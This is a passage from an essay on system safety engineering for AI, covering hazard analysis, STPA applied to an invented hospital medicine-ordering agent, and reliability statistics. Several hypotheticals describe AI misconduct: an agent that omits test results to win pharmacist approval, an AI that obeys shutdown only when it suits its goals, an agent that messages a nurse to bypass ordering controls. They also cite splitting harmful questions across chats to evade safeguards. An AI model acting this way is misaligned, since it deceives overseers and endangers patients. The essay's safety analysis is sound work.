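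Khlaaf's method is also less systematic than it looks. Her lists of users, vectors, characteristics and assets yield more than 10,000 combinations for a single application. Most will be irrelevant, and assessors have to decide which deserve attention with little help from the taxonomy. It is better understood as a checklist that makes some omissions less likely than as a procedure for finding every hazard.

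### One model in two settings

Suppose a retailer and a hospital rent the same language model. The retailer's copywriters use it to draft advertisements for food and cosmetics. The hospital's emergency department uses it for triage. It reads what arriving patients write about their symptoms and suggests how urgently each needs a doctor. The model and its benchmark scores are the same in both places, but the two hazard analyses have little in common.

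| | Marketing text | Triage |
|---|---|---|
| The system | The model, the copywriters, the product records and the approval process | The model, the patients, the triage nurses, the queue and the medical records |
| A hazard | An approved advertisement wrongly says that a product contains no nuts | A patient with an urgent condition is in the non-urgent queue, and nobody is due to check on them |
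| Worst conditions | A reader with a severe allergy trusts the advertisement | The department is crowded and the patient is getting worse |
| People at particular risk | Customers with allergies | Patients who write in a language that the model handles poorly |
| Foreseeable misuse | Staff let customers put medical questions to the model | Nurses accept its suggestions without reading what the patient wrote |
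| A safety requirement | A person must check every ingredient claim against the product records before publication | A nurse must see every patient who reports a listed danger sign within minutes, whatever the model suggests |

Errors in triage and marketing could both kill someone, but the retailer has time to catch them. It can hold an advertisement for a day while somebody checks the ingredients, and this check will catch the error whether the model or a copywriter made it. A patient having a heart attack can't wait a day, so the hospital needs a rule for danger signs that works even when the model is wrong.

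The same trait can also be an asset in one setting and a hazard in the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI by more than 100 experts, describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a user's false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, though their benchmark scores stayed similar to those of more reliable models. A retailer may well want a warm tone, but in triage, a model that agrees with a patient who mistakes a heart attack for indigestion helps create the hazard in the table.

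They cite another experiment, in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI system's help and were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. Nursing differs from labelling data, but the result suggests a requirement that the hospital might otherwise miss: rejecting the model's suggestion should take nurses no more work than accepting it. The retailer needs this requirement less, because its checkers compare the claims with a separate record.

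### The curse of flexibility

Khlaaf thinks that specifying a general model's use makes it possible to assess its risks, but Dobbe doubts that this is enough for many critical settings. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a reply to the first International AI Safety Report, Dobbe (2025) begins by objecting to how the report defines a system. Its glossary includes one or more models and components such as user interfaces and content filters, but leaves out the people. Remedies such as staff training, rules for operators and bans on certain uses therefore fall outside the system that the experts are trying to make safe.

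Dobbe argues that the report also confused safety with the reliability of a model's outputs. Someone can use a highly reliable facial recognition system to persecute a minority, and its reliability makes the harm worse. Conversely, aviation can safely use AI weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong, because crews update them with live measurements and pilots train for sudden changes. Although a model can be reliable by itself, safety is a property of the whole arrangement of people and machines in which it works. *Unsafe at any AUC* also criticizes AI practice for routinely failing to distinguish between component and system.

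His case against general-purpose AI in particular rests on what Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". Materials limit what builders of physical machines can make. Software has no such limits, so developers can keep adding functions until people can no longer understand the result. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which Dobbe co-wrote, therefore distinguishes what software can do from what it can do safely. Leveson finds the most serious problems where "nobody understands what the software should do or even what it should not do".

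When such software causes trouble, developers under commercial pressure tend to add another layer of software instead of reconsidering the design. Dobbe says common safety techniques for language models follow this pattern. Developers take a finished model as given, then train it further on people's ratings of its answers and filter its output. He calls generative AI the epitome of the curse, because nobody can yet explain how a large model works internally. The business model makes this worse because the people who build the AI model are far from the nurses and patients who know what a particular product should do.

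Dobbe concludes that "Safe General-Purpose AI" is an oxymoron. This is a version of the restriction claim, though he states it more cautiously than the slogan suggests. He writes that for many safety-critical settings, the more logical conclusion may be to avoid general-purpose AI and build something simpler that engineers can analyse.

A hospital can avoid some of the risks of a flexible model by restricting its use. If conventional software accepts only one of five urgency levels from the model, the model can't give patients legal advice. But this restriction doesn't help anyone understand why the model chose the lowest level for a patient who needed the highest. A simpler triage model might be easier to inspect, as Dobbe hopes, but he offers no evidence that simpler models make fewer dangerous mistakes. If the general model turned out to be more accurate, choosing the simpler one could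 lead to more deaths. His argument is a good reason to demand more evidence before using a general model in triage, but a weaker reason to rule it out in advance.

### Hazards that follow the model

AI researchers accept that it matters where a model is used, but they object that the developer often releases it before anyone has decided on its use. A safety case then has no single intended use to cover. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that the model's behaviour also depends closely on the instructions and documents that a product supplies to it. A company can therefore change the system considerably by editing a page of text.

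Users and other software extend the system further. A developer can add software that lets a model plan, use tools and act on the internet. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) describes AI agents that work across a chain of tools, data sources and other models, with no independent checks between them. The boundary that analysts draw around such a system may be wrong within a day because the agent has connected to something new.

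Some hazards also come with a model wherever it is used. Help with weapons is the clearest example. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If the retailer's copywriting tool runs on such a model, it may contain the same dangerous knowledge, though nobody would think to look for it when analysing the hazards of advertisements. Researchers have got past safeguards by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions and asking them in separate conversations. Loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, is another hazard that does not depend on the product's stated purpose.

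This weakens the case for relying only on separate assessments of each use. Someone who wants help with a weapon can look for the least protected product built on the model, so the hospital's precautions don't stop them from misusing the retailer's product. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have even less control. People can remove the safeguards and run the model on their own computers, and the developer can't recall the copies or make those people keep to the ODD.

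System safety engineers can answer that even these hazards depend on more than the model. Someone who gets instructions from a model still needs materials, equipment and skill, and Bengio and colleagues discuss controls outside the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. The analysts could define the system as the whole route from a question to an attack, including laboratories and suppliers. *The Conscience Fallacy* argues that no mechanism that controls a single component can show by itself that a risk arising from all the components is tolerable. It accepts that restricting a model's access to dangerous tools can lower the risk.

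This is a fair answer to the claim that system safety doesn't apply to weapons. But it doesn't justify leaving hazard analysis only to deployers, the organisations that put a model to use. The developer is in the best position to test the model before anyone else has it and to remove dangerous material from its training data. If each deployer analyses only its own product, nobody is responsible for either task.

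In practice, developers have organised much of their safety work around dangerous capabilities rather than uses. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Most focus on weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour, and less on harms such as unlawful surveillance. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* adds that it is still unclear which hazardous events the developer of a frontier model should identify. Such a framework might identify the weapons hazard that the retailer would miss, but not the risk of a patient waiting in the wrong queue.

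### What a claim of safety has to specify

In *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, David Manheim, who works on AI risk, makes a more basic objection to calling a general model safe. His example is a metal rod, which a manufacturer can rate for a certain load, duration and temperature range without knowing where it will be used. A tester can then find that the rod fails to meet its rating. Nobody has written a similar standard for a language model, stating what it must not do and where people must not use it. Without one, Manheim argues, testing the model's safety is meaningless, because no result would count as failure. He calls a released model unsafe unless its developer has said what people can safely use it for, verified it against a relevant standard and told people not to use it for anything else.

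Several readers objected in the comments. One pointed out that a rod in a car would be just as safe if the standard for it did not exist, although using it would then be foolish. Another noted that there is no standard for grizzly bears, yet people can talk sensibly about when a bear is safe. These objections show that the essay slips from "nobody has shown that this model is safe" to "this model is unsafe". Manheim accepted that some things are safe despite our ignorance, but said he was criticizing people who claim to know that a model is safe without having any idea what would make it unsafe.

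Other readers defended testing. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, had tried to get OpenAI's GPT-4 to do dangerous things and failed. One commenter argued that this was evidence of safety even without a standard, because ARC would have been more likely to succeed if the model were easier to make dangerous. This seems right, and Manheim did not object to such tests. He replied that people who can recognise some kinds of danger already have an idea of what "unsafe" means.

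A further objection was that only applications can be unsafe, except in the case of models that develop goals of their own. The same commenter was still impressed by ARC's result, which suggested that GPT-4 was unlikely to fail in certain dangerous ways in any system that was not already dangerous. The equivalent for a car would be showing that the entertainment system never takes over the steering. Another reader said that car makers don't always isolate the two as well as one would expect.

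In the discussion Manheim narrowed his title to the more defensible principle that nobody can claim a system is safe in some respect without being able to say what would make it unsafe in that respect. This version survives the objections, but it demands less than Khlaaf and Dobbe do, because it requires a stated harm rather than a stated use. Testers can check whether a model gives a novice working instructions for a nerve agent without knowing whether it will write advertisements or sort patients. But putting a patient in the wrong queue isn't a defined failure until someone has described the queue. A developer can therefore make some limited safety claims about an unbounded model, but can't claim that the model is safe in general.

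### Who answers for an unbounded model

Defining permitted uses works for a deployer that has one use and can enforce its limits. The hospital can say who is in the system, list hazards, write requirements and stop using the model if it can't meet them. It can do this without solving the general problem of evaluating a model for every use, so an organisation can't cite that problem as an excuse not to analyse its own product.

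Responsibility above that level could be divided as it is for the rod. The manufacturer is responsible for the rod's rating, and the builder for choosing a rod whose rating suits the job. Likewise, a model's developer could be responsible for its stated limits and for hazards that appear in every setting, and the deployer for the rest. The comparison is limited because a builder can rely on a load rating in a new structure, whereas the hospital may learn very little about triage from a benchmark score. Bengio and colleagues cite another study, of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses.

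The hospital also knows less than the developer. Bengio and colleagues note that developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose during development and how the model performed in internal tests, and that they keep much of this to themselves. Dobbe argues that once developers know how a system tends to malfunction, they can foresee the resulting harm and should not leave lay users to prevent it. Companies commonly publish acceptable-use policies, which state limits much as Tesla's guidance did. A company that hosts its own model can enforce its policy by closing accounts, but the developer of an open-weight model can put conditions in the licence and still can't switch off copies that others have downloaded.

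The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, whose informal reviewers included Dobbe, moves closer to his position. It now defines safety as being unlikely to cause harm, whereas the first edition referred to avoiding harmful outputs. It also lists system safety analysis, including STPA, among methods for assessing risk, and mentions human factors and environmental conditions. But it still defines a system as models and other components, such as a chat interface. People are included only indirectly, in a separate entry for the deployment environment, which covers the use case and the institutional context.

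Bengio and colleagues describe the problem of responsibility without resolving it, in keeping with their policy of making no recommendations. They say that tests before release can't anticipate every way a model might fail, partly because its possible uses are so diverse. Model developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility, and it is uncertain whether existing liability law can deal with the resulting harms. They say a key challenge for policymakers is to determine which of these parties is best placed to reduce each risk. They also say it is unclear who should be held accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model to do harm.

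## Finding the hazards of an AI system with STPA

Once a hospital has decided what its system includes and is for, it can start looking for hazards. STPA, the hazard analysis method built on Leveson's STAMP model, has the best claim of any existing method to suit AI, because its users do not assume that an accident begins with a broken part. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and John Thomas of MIT claim that engineers can use STPA early in development to identify "unknown unknowns" that people previously found only in operation. Thomas also co-wrote much of the evidence for the method.

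STPA has four steps. Analysts list losses and hazards, draw the system's control structure, look for unsafe control actions, and work out the scenarios that could cause them. The example here is an invented hospital where an AI agent orders medicines. The agent reads patients' records, places orders through the hospital's ordering software, and changes or stops them as patients' conditions change. A pharmacist checks each order and a nurse gives the doses. A real analysis of such a hospital would be many times longer.

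### Losses and hazards

The hospital's most serious loss is the death or injury of a patient, but there are others. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to software that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. Besides death and injury, the paper lists wasted time, damage to the responsible doctor's reputation and loss of patients' privacy. Analysts trace every later finding back to a loss, so they are unlikely to find the causes of a loss that nobody listed.

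For death or injury, the hospital's analysts might write down two hazards:

- **Hazard 1:** the ordering software holds an active order for a dose that is unsafe for the patient's current condition.
- **Hazard 2:** a patient who needs a medicine has no active order for it.

Either hazard could kill a patient in bad enough conditions, such as a busy night with an inexperienced nurse, though neither does harm if a nurse notices the mistake in time. For each hazard, the analysts write a constraint that rules it out. For hazard 1, the constraint is that no active order may be unsafe for the patient's current condition. They add a fallback: if such an order does exist, somebody must find and cancel it before the patient gets the dose.

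Reducing one hazard can increase the other. An agent that never ordered anything would avoid hazard 1 completely, but patients would die of untreated infections.

### The control structure

In the second step, analysts draw who or what controls each part of the system, with which commands and on what feedback.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines committee | Set the agent's limits; suspend the agent | Incident reports, figures on rejected orders |
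| Doctor | Set the aim of treatment; override an order; cancel an order | Examinations, test results, the agent's summaries |
| Agent | Order a medicine; change a dose; stop a medicine | The patient's record, including test results and doses given |
| Pharmacist | Release an order; reject an order | The order, the agent's reasons, the patient's record |
| Nurse | Give a dose; withhold a dose | The patient's condition, the medicine chart |

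The agent's process model is its representation of the patient, including weight, allergies, kidney function and the doses already given, all of which comes from the record. The analysts have found a gap in the feedback before considering any mistakes, because the agent receives a nurse's observations only if the nurse enters them somewhere the agent reads. For example, a nurse may notice that a patient is confused or passing very little urine, either of which can be a sign of failing kidneys.

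Who controls whom can also depend on hospital policy. The sepsis software nominally advised doctors, but Rismani and colleagues point out that it effectively became a controller if the hospital required doctors to act on its warnings. Similarly, if managers expect pharmacists to release the agent's orders within two minutes, the pharmacists may just carry out the agent's decisions, even though the diagram shows them as a check on the agent.

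### Unsafe control actions

The third step is to consider four ways that each command can be unsafe. A controller may fail to give the command when it is needed, give it when it is dangerous, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue it for too long or stop it too soon. The table shows this step for one of the agent's commands, ordering gentamicin, an antibiotic for serious infections. The kidneys clear gentamicin from the body, and it can damage them if it builds up.

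| Kind | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent does not order gentamicin for a patient with sepsis who needs it | 2 |
| Given when dangerous | The agent orders a standard repeat dose for a patient whose kidneys are failing | 1 |
| Wrong time or order | The agent orders the first dose hours after the signs of sepsis appear | 2 |
| Wrong duration | The agent keeps a daily order running after the patient should have stopped taking the drug | 1 |

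Each entry names a controller, a command, how the command is unsafe, the context and the hazard. The context matters because an order that saves one patient can injure another. At this stage the analysts don't ask how likely the action is or whether an existing safeguard would catch it. They analyze the human controllers in the same way, since a pharmacist can release an order too early just as the agent can place one too early. The 12 commands in the hospital's control structure yield 48 questions, four for each command, and many of them will have several answers.

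### Two scenarios and their constraints

In the last step, the analysts ask why a controller would take an unsafe action. One example is the repeat dose for a patient with failing kidneys. On Monday the patient's kidney test is normal and the agent orders gentamicin once a day. By Tuesday morning the kidneys are getting worse. A nurse takes blood at eight, and the laboratory will report at noon, as it usually does. At ten the agent reviews the order, finds Monday's normal result and renews the dose. The pharmacist sees the same result, reads the agent's note that kidney function is normal, and releases the order. The nurse gives the dose at eleven.

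Nothing in this scenario has failed. The laboratory is on time, and the agent applies the right dosing rule to the latest result it has. But its process model is a day old, and the pharmacist's supposedly independent check relies on the same old data. Two constraints follow:

- The ordering software must hold each repeat dose of gentamicin until the record contains an acceptable kidney test taken since the previous dose.
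- If a new test shows that the kidneys are failing, the software must suspend any dose that a pharmacist has already released until a doctor reviews it.

The analysts have to check whether these constraints create new hazards. The first constraint applies only to repeat doses, because a patient with sepsis might otherwise wait hours for a blood test before the initial dose (hazard 2).

The second scenario concerns the order that runs for too long. On Friday a doctor starts gentamicin, meaning to replace it when the laboratory has identified the bacteria. The result arrives on Sunday and points to a safer antibiotic. A different doctor is now on duty, orders the safer drug and assumes that the agent will stop the old one. The agent can stop medicines, but its developers instructed it to leave antibiotics running until a doctor confirms, because stopping too early is dangerous too. The doctor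 and the developers have each acted sensibly, and the patient gets both drugs. The constraints might be:

- Every antibiotic order must have an end date, after which it lapses unless a doctor renews it.
- Before an order lapses, the software must alert the doctor on duty, who may not be the doctor who started it.

All four constraints apply to ordinary software. Engineers don't need to know how the AI model works to test whether the software holds a dose, which supports the claim that much of the safety process carries over to AI. The constraints do less about the agent's medical judgement. To catch missing antibiotic orders, the hospital could add an alarm for patients whose readings suggest sepsis and who have no such order. But the alarm would work only for patients who fit its rule, and the hospital presumably bought the agent to help with those who don't.

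Real clinical software has similar problems. MIT's list of STPA publications describes a 2025 analysis in which Thomas, Leveson and two colleagues identified seven recurring weaknesses in health software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. These included delayed or unused feedback and rules in the software that no clinician was responsible for.

### The fertiliser plant comparison

A method can produce plausible scenarios like these without being better than the alternatives. Thomas co-wrote a 2022 study of a fertiliser plant that Leveson considers the most scientific comparison of STPA and HAZOP. Before the plant's carbon dioxide removal system went into service, an experienced team carried out a HAZOP, and other experts reviewed the results. The HAZOP produced 436 actions, many of them about alarms, interlocks and procedures.

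The plant later had a hydrogen fire, partly because the HAZOP team had missed a requirement to cut off the seal gas when the methanator, one of the plant's reactors, shut down automatically. A second team then applied STPA to the same system. Its members did not know about the fire and could use only information from before the plant started operating. They identified the causes of the fire and the corrective actions that the company had worked out afterwards. The STPA team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, had less than half the time and knew the plant less well, though it could ask questions that arose from the analysis.

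Both teams found physical problems such as blocked valves, but the HAZOP team did not adequately consider missing logic in the automation, conflicts between controllers or operators' false assumptions about what the automation would do. Leveson's list of flaws includes an automatic shutdown that works in every case but one. People who supervise an AI system are likely to face this kind of problem often, so the result is encouraging for anyone who wants to use STPA on AI.

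But the study covered only one plant, where HAZOP had already missed something. It can show that STPA would have caught what HAZOP missed, but not how often HAZOP catches something that STPA would miss. A fairer test would include plants where HAZOP had succeeded. Thomas also had a stake in the result as a developer of STPA, as does Leveson, who gives this account. She does criticise earlier comparisons for pitting expert HAZOP teams against beginners in STPA.

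### What aviation regulators found

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a larger test, sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Staff from the American, European and Brazilian aviation authorities, NASA and the UN's civil aviation agency learned STPA and applied it to real aircraft systems that had already gone through the standard safety process. They then compared their findings with events in service that they had not known about.

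*Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (vanHoudt and Thomas, 2025), a set of slides on the project, gives an example from engine control. An automatic function shuts down an engine that is stuck at high thrust. If the function doesn't command the shutdown when the crew abandons a take-off, the aircraft may run off the runway. If it commands the shutdown in flight, the aircraft may lose the thrust it needs to stay up. The function can also give the command too late to help, or keep giving it after the problem is over, when the crew needs to restart the engine.

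The participants found three catastrophic design flaws in aircraft that were already flying. One flaw allowed three systems that were all working properly to together shut down both engines if the crew moved the thrust levers faster than usual in certain conditions. vanHoudt and Thomas say the STPA findings exactly matched flaws behind two incidents, in 2016 and 2018, when both engines of an aircraft flamed out. After the 2018 incident, the aircraft landed but was stuck on the runway because the crew couldn't restart the engines. Maintenance staff couldn't find the problem, because no component had failed.

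When the project also asked participants about STPA, all of them said it would produce important safety insights beyond those of current processes, and 87% said it should be part of safety assessments. Fewer (69%) thought STPA would have caught the Boeing 737 MAX's automation and human-factors problems more reliably than current practice, while 6% did not and a quarter gave no answer. The percentages are consistent with a group of only 16 people.

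These opinions are weaker evidence than the matched flaws, especially because Thomas was the evaluation's lead author. The matches are good evidence that STPA finds real flaws that certification overlooked, but they don't show how many flaws STPA missed or how many of its other findings were false alarms. The FAA published the evaluation with a notice that it is not FAA policy.

The participants thought regulators could use methods like STPA to evaluate new technologies that have no historical record from which to calculate failure rates, an advantage particularly relevant to AI. But the survey's examples of future technologies were increasing autonomy and electric aircraft that take off vertically, so agreement that STPA suits these is only indirect evidence about language models.

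### Applications to AI

Researchers have been slow to try such methods on AI. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a report led by Google DeepMind, summarises an earlier study in which Rismani and others asked machine-learning researchers about FMEA and STPA. Both methods could help in principle, but it was unclear whether anyone was using them in practice.

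FMEA would suit the medicine agent less well than STPA. The analyst would list "the agent calculates the wrong dose" as a component failure, but would also have to score its likelihood, and nobody would know how. The analyst could easily miss the case of the patient who got two antibiotics, because no component failed.

Rismani and colleagues later tested whether STPA's steps work on AI. They chose three systems that differ in how they learn and how people use them. The sepsis software uses linear regression, a simple statistical method. An insulin system under development in Canada learns by trial and error to adjust a diabetic patient's doses without human involvement. The third system generates images from text, and artists use it for storyboards. For the sepsis case, the lead author met the developers once and relied mainly on a published paper. For the insulin case, she met monthly with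 two researchers for eight months. For the image generators, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people.

The team hardly had to change the search for unsafe control actions, but they changed other steps more. They broadened the losses to include harms such as reduced creative diversity, and allowed an AI component to be a controller in one context and controlled in another. They also added scenarios that analysts of conventional systems seldom consider, in which retraining, an update or wider use changes what the system can do and its safeguards aren't updated to match. In the sepsis case, they found a hazard that checking the model alone would miss, because a model that passes an accuracy test could still contribute to a baby's death if a doctor trusted or misread an imperfect warning.

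The team compared its hazards with the literature and with experts' opinions, but not with another method's findings or with later incidents. None of the three systems was an agent of the kind that orders medicines. The insulin system comes closest, since it controls a drug without waiting for a person, but it has one narrow task. Bowers and Thomas also applied STPA to an aircraft controlled by a neural network, in a 2023 paper that was presented to flight test engineers and is included in MIT's list.

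Others have tried STPA on the most advanced general-purpose models. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius notes that the leading developers' safety frameworks mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but no systematic method for finding hazards. He applied all four steps of STPA to another group's published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, concentrating on one loss and developing scenarios for four unsafe control actions. He concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss. This is reasonable, but he did not have a second team analyse the same agent without STPA, so the study doesn't measure the difference.

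He also answers the objection that the method is too slow for AI companies. In a Google pilot on service reliability, two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects. If they had done the analysis at the outset, it would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a similar case, an AI agent that writes code inside a generic AI company. They reconstructed the company's controls from public documents and applied STPA and two related methods. They thought fault trees, HAZOP and FMEA were less suitable, partly because loss of control can develop gradually with no identifiable failure to start from. STPA needed almost no adaptation. Using it, they found, among other things, that a correct decision to shut down the agent might come too late because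 warnings or approvals took too long.

The other methods found different problems. A review of published safety frameworks found someone with authority to widen a model's use but no one with authority to narrow it. Carlucci and colleagues stress that such a person may exist without appearing in public documents. They also found that safeguards can weaken gradually as staff grant exceptions and reviewers get busier, even when everyone follows the rules. Testing the model alone would reveal none of these problems.

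They acknowledge that different analysts would probably draw different control structures and identify different hazards, and that nobody can confirm the findings without a company's internal data. They also decline to rank the hazards, because without such data a ranking would seem more precise than it is.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) is more an aid to STPA than an application of it. It tabulates ways AI can undermine each part of a control loop, as prompts for analysts at the fourth step. Barrett and colleagues warn that commands given at the wrong time or for the wrong duration may be the hardest to prevent, because an AI system can act much faster than the people supervising it. Their table covers only simple systems in which people control a process that contains AI. It leaves out multi-agent systems,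 self-improving systems and AI acting as the controller, so it would not cover the hospital's agent.

The studies of advanced models are not very independent of one another. Fillingham co-wrote both papers on loss of control, and Mylius advised on both. The studies show that analysts can carry out STPA on such systems and get specific, checkable results. But none includes a test like the ones on the hydrogen fire and the engine flameouts, where analysts who didn't know about an incident found its causes. A company that has had a serious AI incident could run such a test by giving an outside team the design documents from before the incident and seeing whether STPA leads them to the cause.

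### A controller with the wrong goal

The hospital's two scenarios had familiar causes, such as old data and a confused handover. Suppose instead that developers trained the medicine agent to write orders that pharmacists accept, because they took acceptance as a sign of a good order. The agent learned to describe patients in whatever way gets orders accepted, sometimes leaving out a test result that might lead a pharmacist to reject the order.

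STPA can treat this cause as an error in the control algorithm, the rule by which a controller selects commands. Barrett and colleagues include a more extreme example, in which an AI system's goals differ from those its designers intended, and it complies with commands such as a shutdown only when they don't interfere with its own goals.

Deriving a constraint is harder. Reversing the scenario gives "the agent must pursue the patient's interests rather than the pharmacist's approval", which is true but hard to enforce. Engineers need a gauge and a valve to keep a reactor below its maximum pressure, but they have no comparable gauge for a model's goals and have to infer them largely from its behaviour.

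Gabriel and colleagues raise a more general version of this problem. They say that software safety engineering relies on a control structure that people have explicitly programmed. An AI model learns its control structure in training, so it is hard to check whether an analysis is complete. They accept that some older methods apply to AI, but they do not accept that developers can rely on those methods alone.

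The objection is too broad if its proponents mean it to cover STPA. Analysts have used STPA for years on organisations full of people, who aren't programmed either. Barrett and colleagues point out that people are also somewhat inscrutable and sometimes deceptive, and that a chief executive controls an organisation that collectively knows far more than any one person. Leveson adds that STPA covers intentional as well as unintentional causes of loss, so analysts can include a deceptive agent without knowing why it deceives.

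This suggests the engineers' answer: constrain the agent's actions instead of its goals. The pharmacist must get test results directly from the laboratory, not from the agent's summary, and the agent must not be able to edit those results. The medicines committee must be able to cut off the agent's access using software that the agent can't alter. The hospital can enforce these constraints whatever the agent's goal is. It already constrains people this way when it requires two signatures for dangerous drugs without investigating each signer's motives.

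This answer works well for the medicine agent because its orders can reach a patient only through the pharmacist and the nurse. It works less well for an agent with broad access to computers, which could cause harm in many ways, each needing its own constraint. The comparison with people also weakens as AI becomes more capable. Barrett and colleagues concede that AI may differ from people in the speed and scale of its deception, and that controlling a superintelligent AI is a different challenge from controlling a large organisation. They say their framework does not address alignment, and they leave open whether it applies to AI at or beyond human level.

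So STPA can yield enforceable constraints on the effects of a bad goal, but it doesn't give developers a way to produce a good one. If the constraints are strong enough, the hospital may not need to know the goal. If they are not, the analysis is still useful. Barrett and colleagues suggest that it may help designers see that a system they are considering is uncontrollable and should not be built. An engineer who holds the restriction claim would count this as a success for the method. An AI researcher might reply that if a company is going to build the system anyway, its engineers still need a way to make it safe.

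### Hazards that analysts cannot imagine

Leveson's claim about unknown unknowns is partly plausible. Analysts take a command such as "stop a medicine" and ask what happens if nobody gives it. They may then find a case nobody had thought of, without having to imagine an accident from beginning to end. The engine flaws are good evidence that this works, since the systems' developers and certifiers had overlooked them.

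The analysts still have to supply the contexts. They wrote down "when the patient's kidneys are failing" because somebody on the team knew how the body clears gentamicin. If nobody knows that two drugs interact, the 48 questions won't reveal it. They also have to know which commands the agent can give. Suppose the hospital lets its agent send messages to staff, and it asks a nurse to give a dose immediately and says that the paperwork will follow. This request bypasses the ordering software and every constraint in it. The analysts missed it because their list of the agent's commands had only three entries. They could add a fourth, but an agent with general access to computers has too many possible actions to list. Blocking everything not on the list would make the analysis possible again, but it would give up some of the flexibility people buy general-purpose AI for.

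Researchers who have applied STPA to AI claim less for it than Leveson does. Barrett and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no hazard analysis method can guarantee to find every hazard. Rismani and colleagues say their version can't ensure that analysts are exhaustive, but makes it easier for others to see and challenge what the analysts left out. Their prompt about changing capabilities is a reminder that next year's model may do things this year's can't, but analysts still have to work out what those things are.

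Rismani and colleagues recommend having several analysts with different backgrounds and comparing their lists. Mylius thinks language models could take over part of the work, because STPA divides it into small tasks that people can check. Carlucci and colleagues used one model to suggest scenarios and another to group them, but caution that this can skew which scenarios people consider and does not guarantee full coverage.

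Comparing two teams' lists can also give a rough estimate of how many scenarios both missed. If one team finds 40 scenarios, another finds 50, and 20 are on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's scenarios. If it also found half of all the scenarios, there are about 100 in total (40 × 50 / 20), and about 30 are on neither list. But the calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every scenario is equally easy to find. If both teams have the same training and tend to miss the same scenarios, their lists will overlap more, and the estimate will be too low.

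## Estimating likelihood and setting tolerable risk

A hospital can't deal with every hazard at once, even if its list of them is complete. It has to decide which matter most, how much protection each one needs, and when the remaining risk is low enough to start using the system. Engineers in safety-critical industries make these decisions with numbers or classes that stand in for them. They can usually say how bad a harm would be, but saying how often it will happen is harder, and for software this was already a notorious problem in the early 1990s.

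### From a hazard to a target

In Khlaaf's scheme for AI, which builds on MIL-STD-882E, assessors place each hazard in one of four severity classes. The highest includes death and permanent total disability, and the lowest covers injuries and errors without long-term harm. They also assign the hazard one of five frequency classes, from "frequent" to "improbable". Together, the two classes give a hazard risk index, such as 1A for a catastrophic hazard that arises frequently, which the team uses to decide what to fix first.

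The classes are coarse. The class that Khlaaf chose for the biased language model, "occasional", runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, so two hazards with the same index can differ a hundredfold in likelihood. The highest severity class also has no upper limit, so an error that kills one patient and one that kills a million people both count as catastrophic.

Protective equipment needs a more exact target, which engineers express as a safety integrity level (SIL). Suppose the control system of a chemical reactor lets the pressure rise too far about once a year, and the company will tolerate a rupture once in 2,000 years (the numbers are invented). An automatic shutdown must fail no more than once in 2,000 demands, meaning the times it has to act. The tables in Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels an overview of system design risk analysis* place this within SIL 3, which covers one failure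 in 1,000 to one in 10,000 demands.

For equipment that works continuously, such as flight controls, engineers count dangerous failures per hour instead. The best-known requirement in civil aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows why a large fleet needs a rate this low. If 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years and one system on each just meets the requirement, there is about a 1 in 10 chance that the system will fail catastrophically on at least one of them, and each aircraft has many such systems.

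### What a clean test can prove

The obvious way to check that a system meets its target is to run it many times and count the failures. If the trials are independent and the system fails each one with the same probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can set an upper limit on the failure rate *p* by finding the value that would give such a run a 5% chance of occurring. That value solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* is about −ln 0.05, or 3.0. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/*n*.

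The same rule works for hours of operation. To show that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours, engineers need about 3 billion hours without a failure. That is 340,000 years for one machine, or 34 years for 10,000 machines running side by side. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce the requirements given in IEC 61508:

| Level | Failures per demand | Clean demands needed (95%) | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours needed (95%) |
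|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
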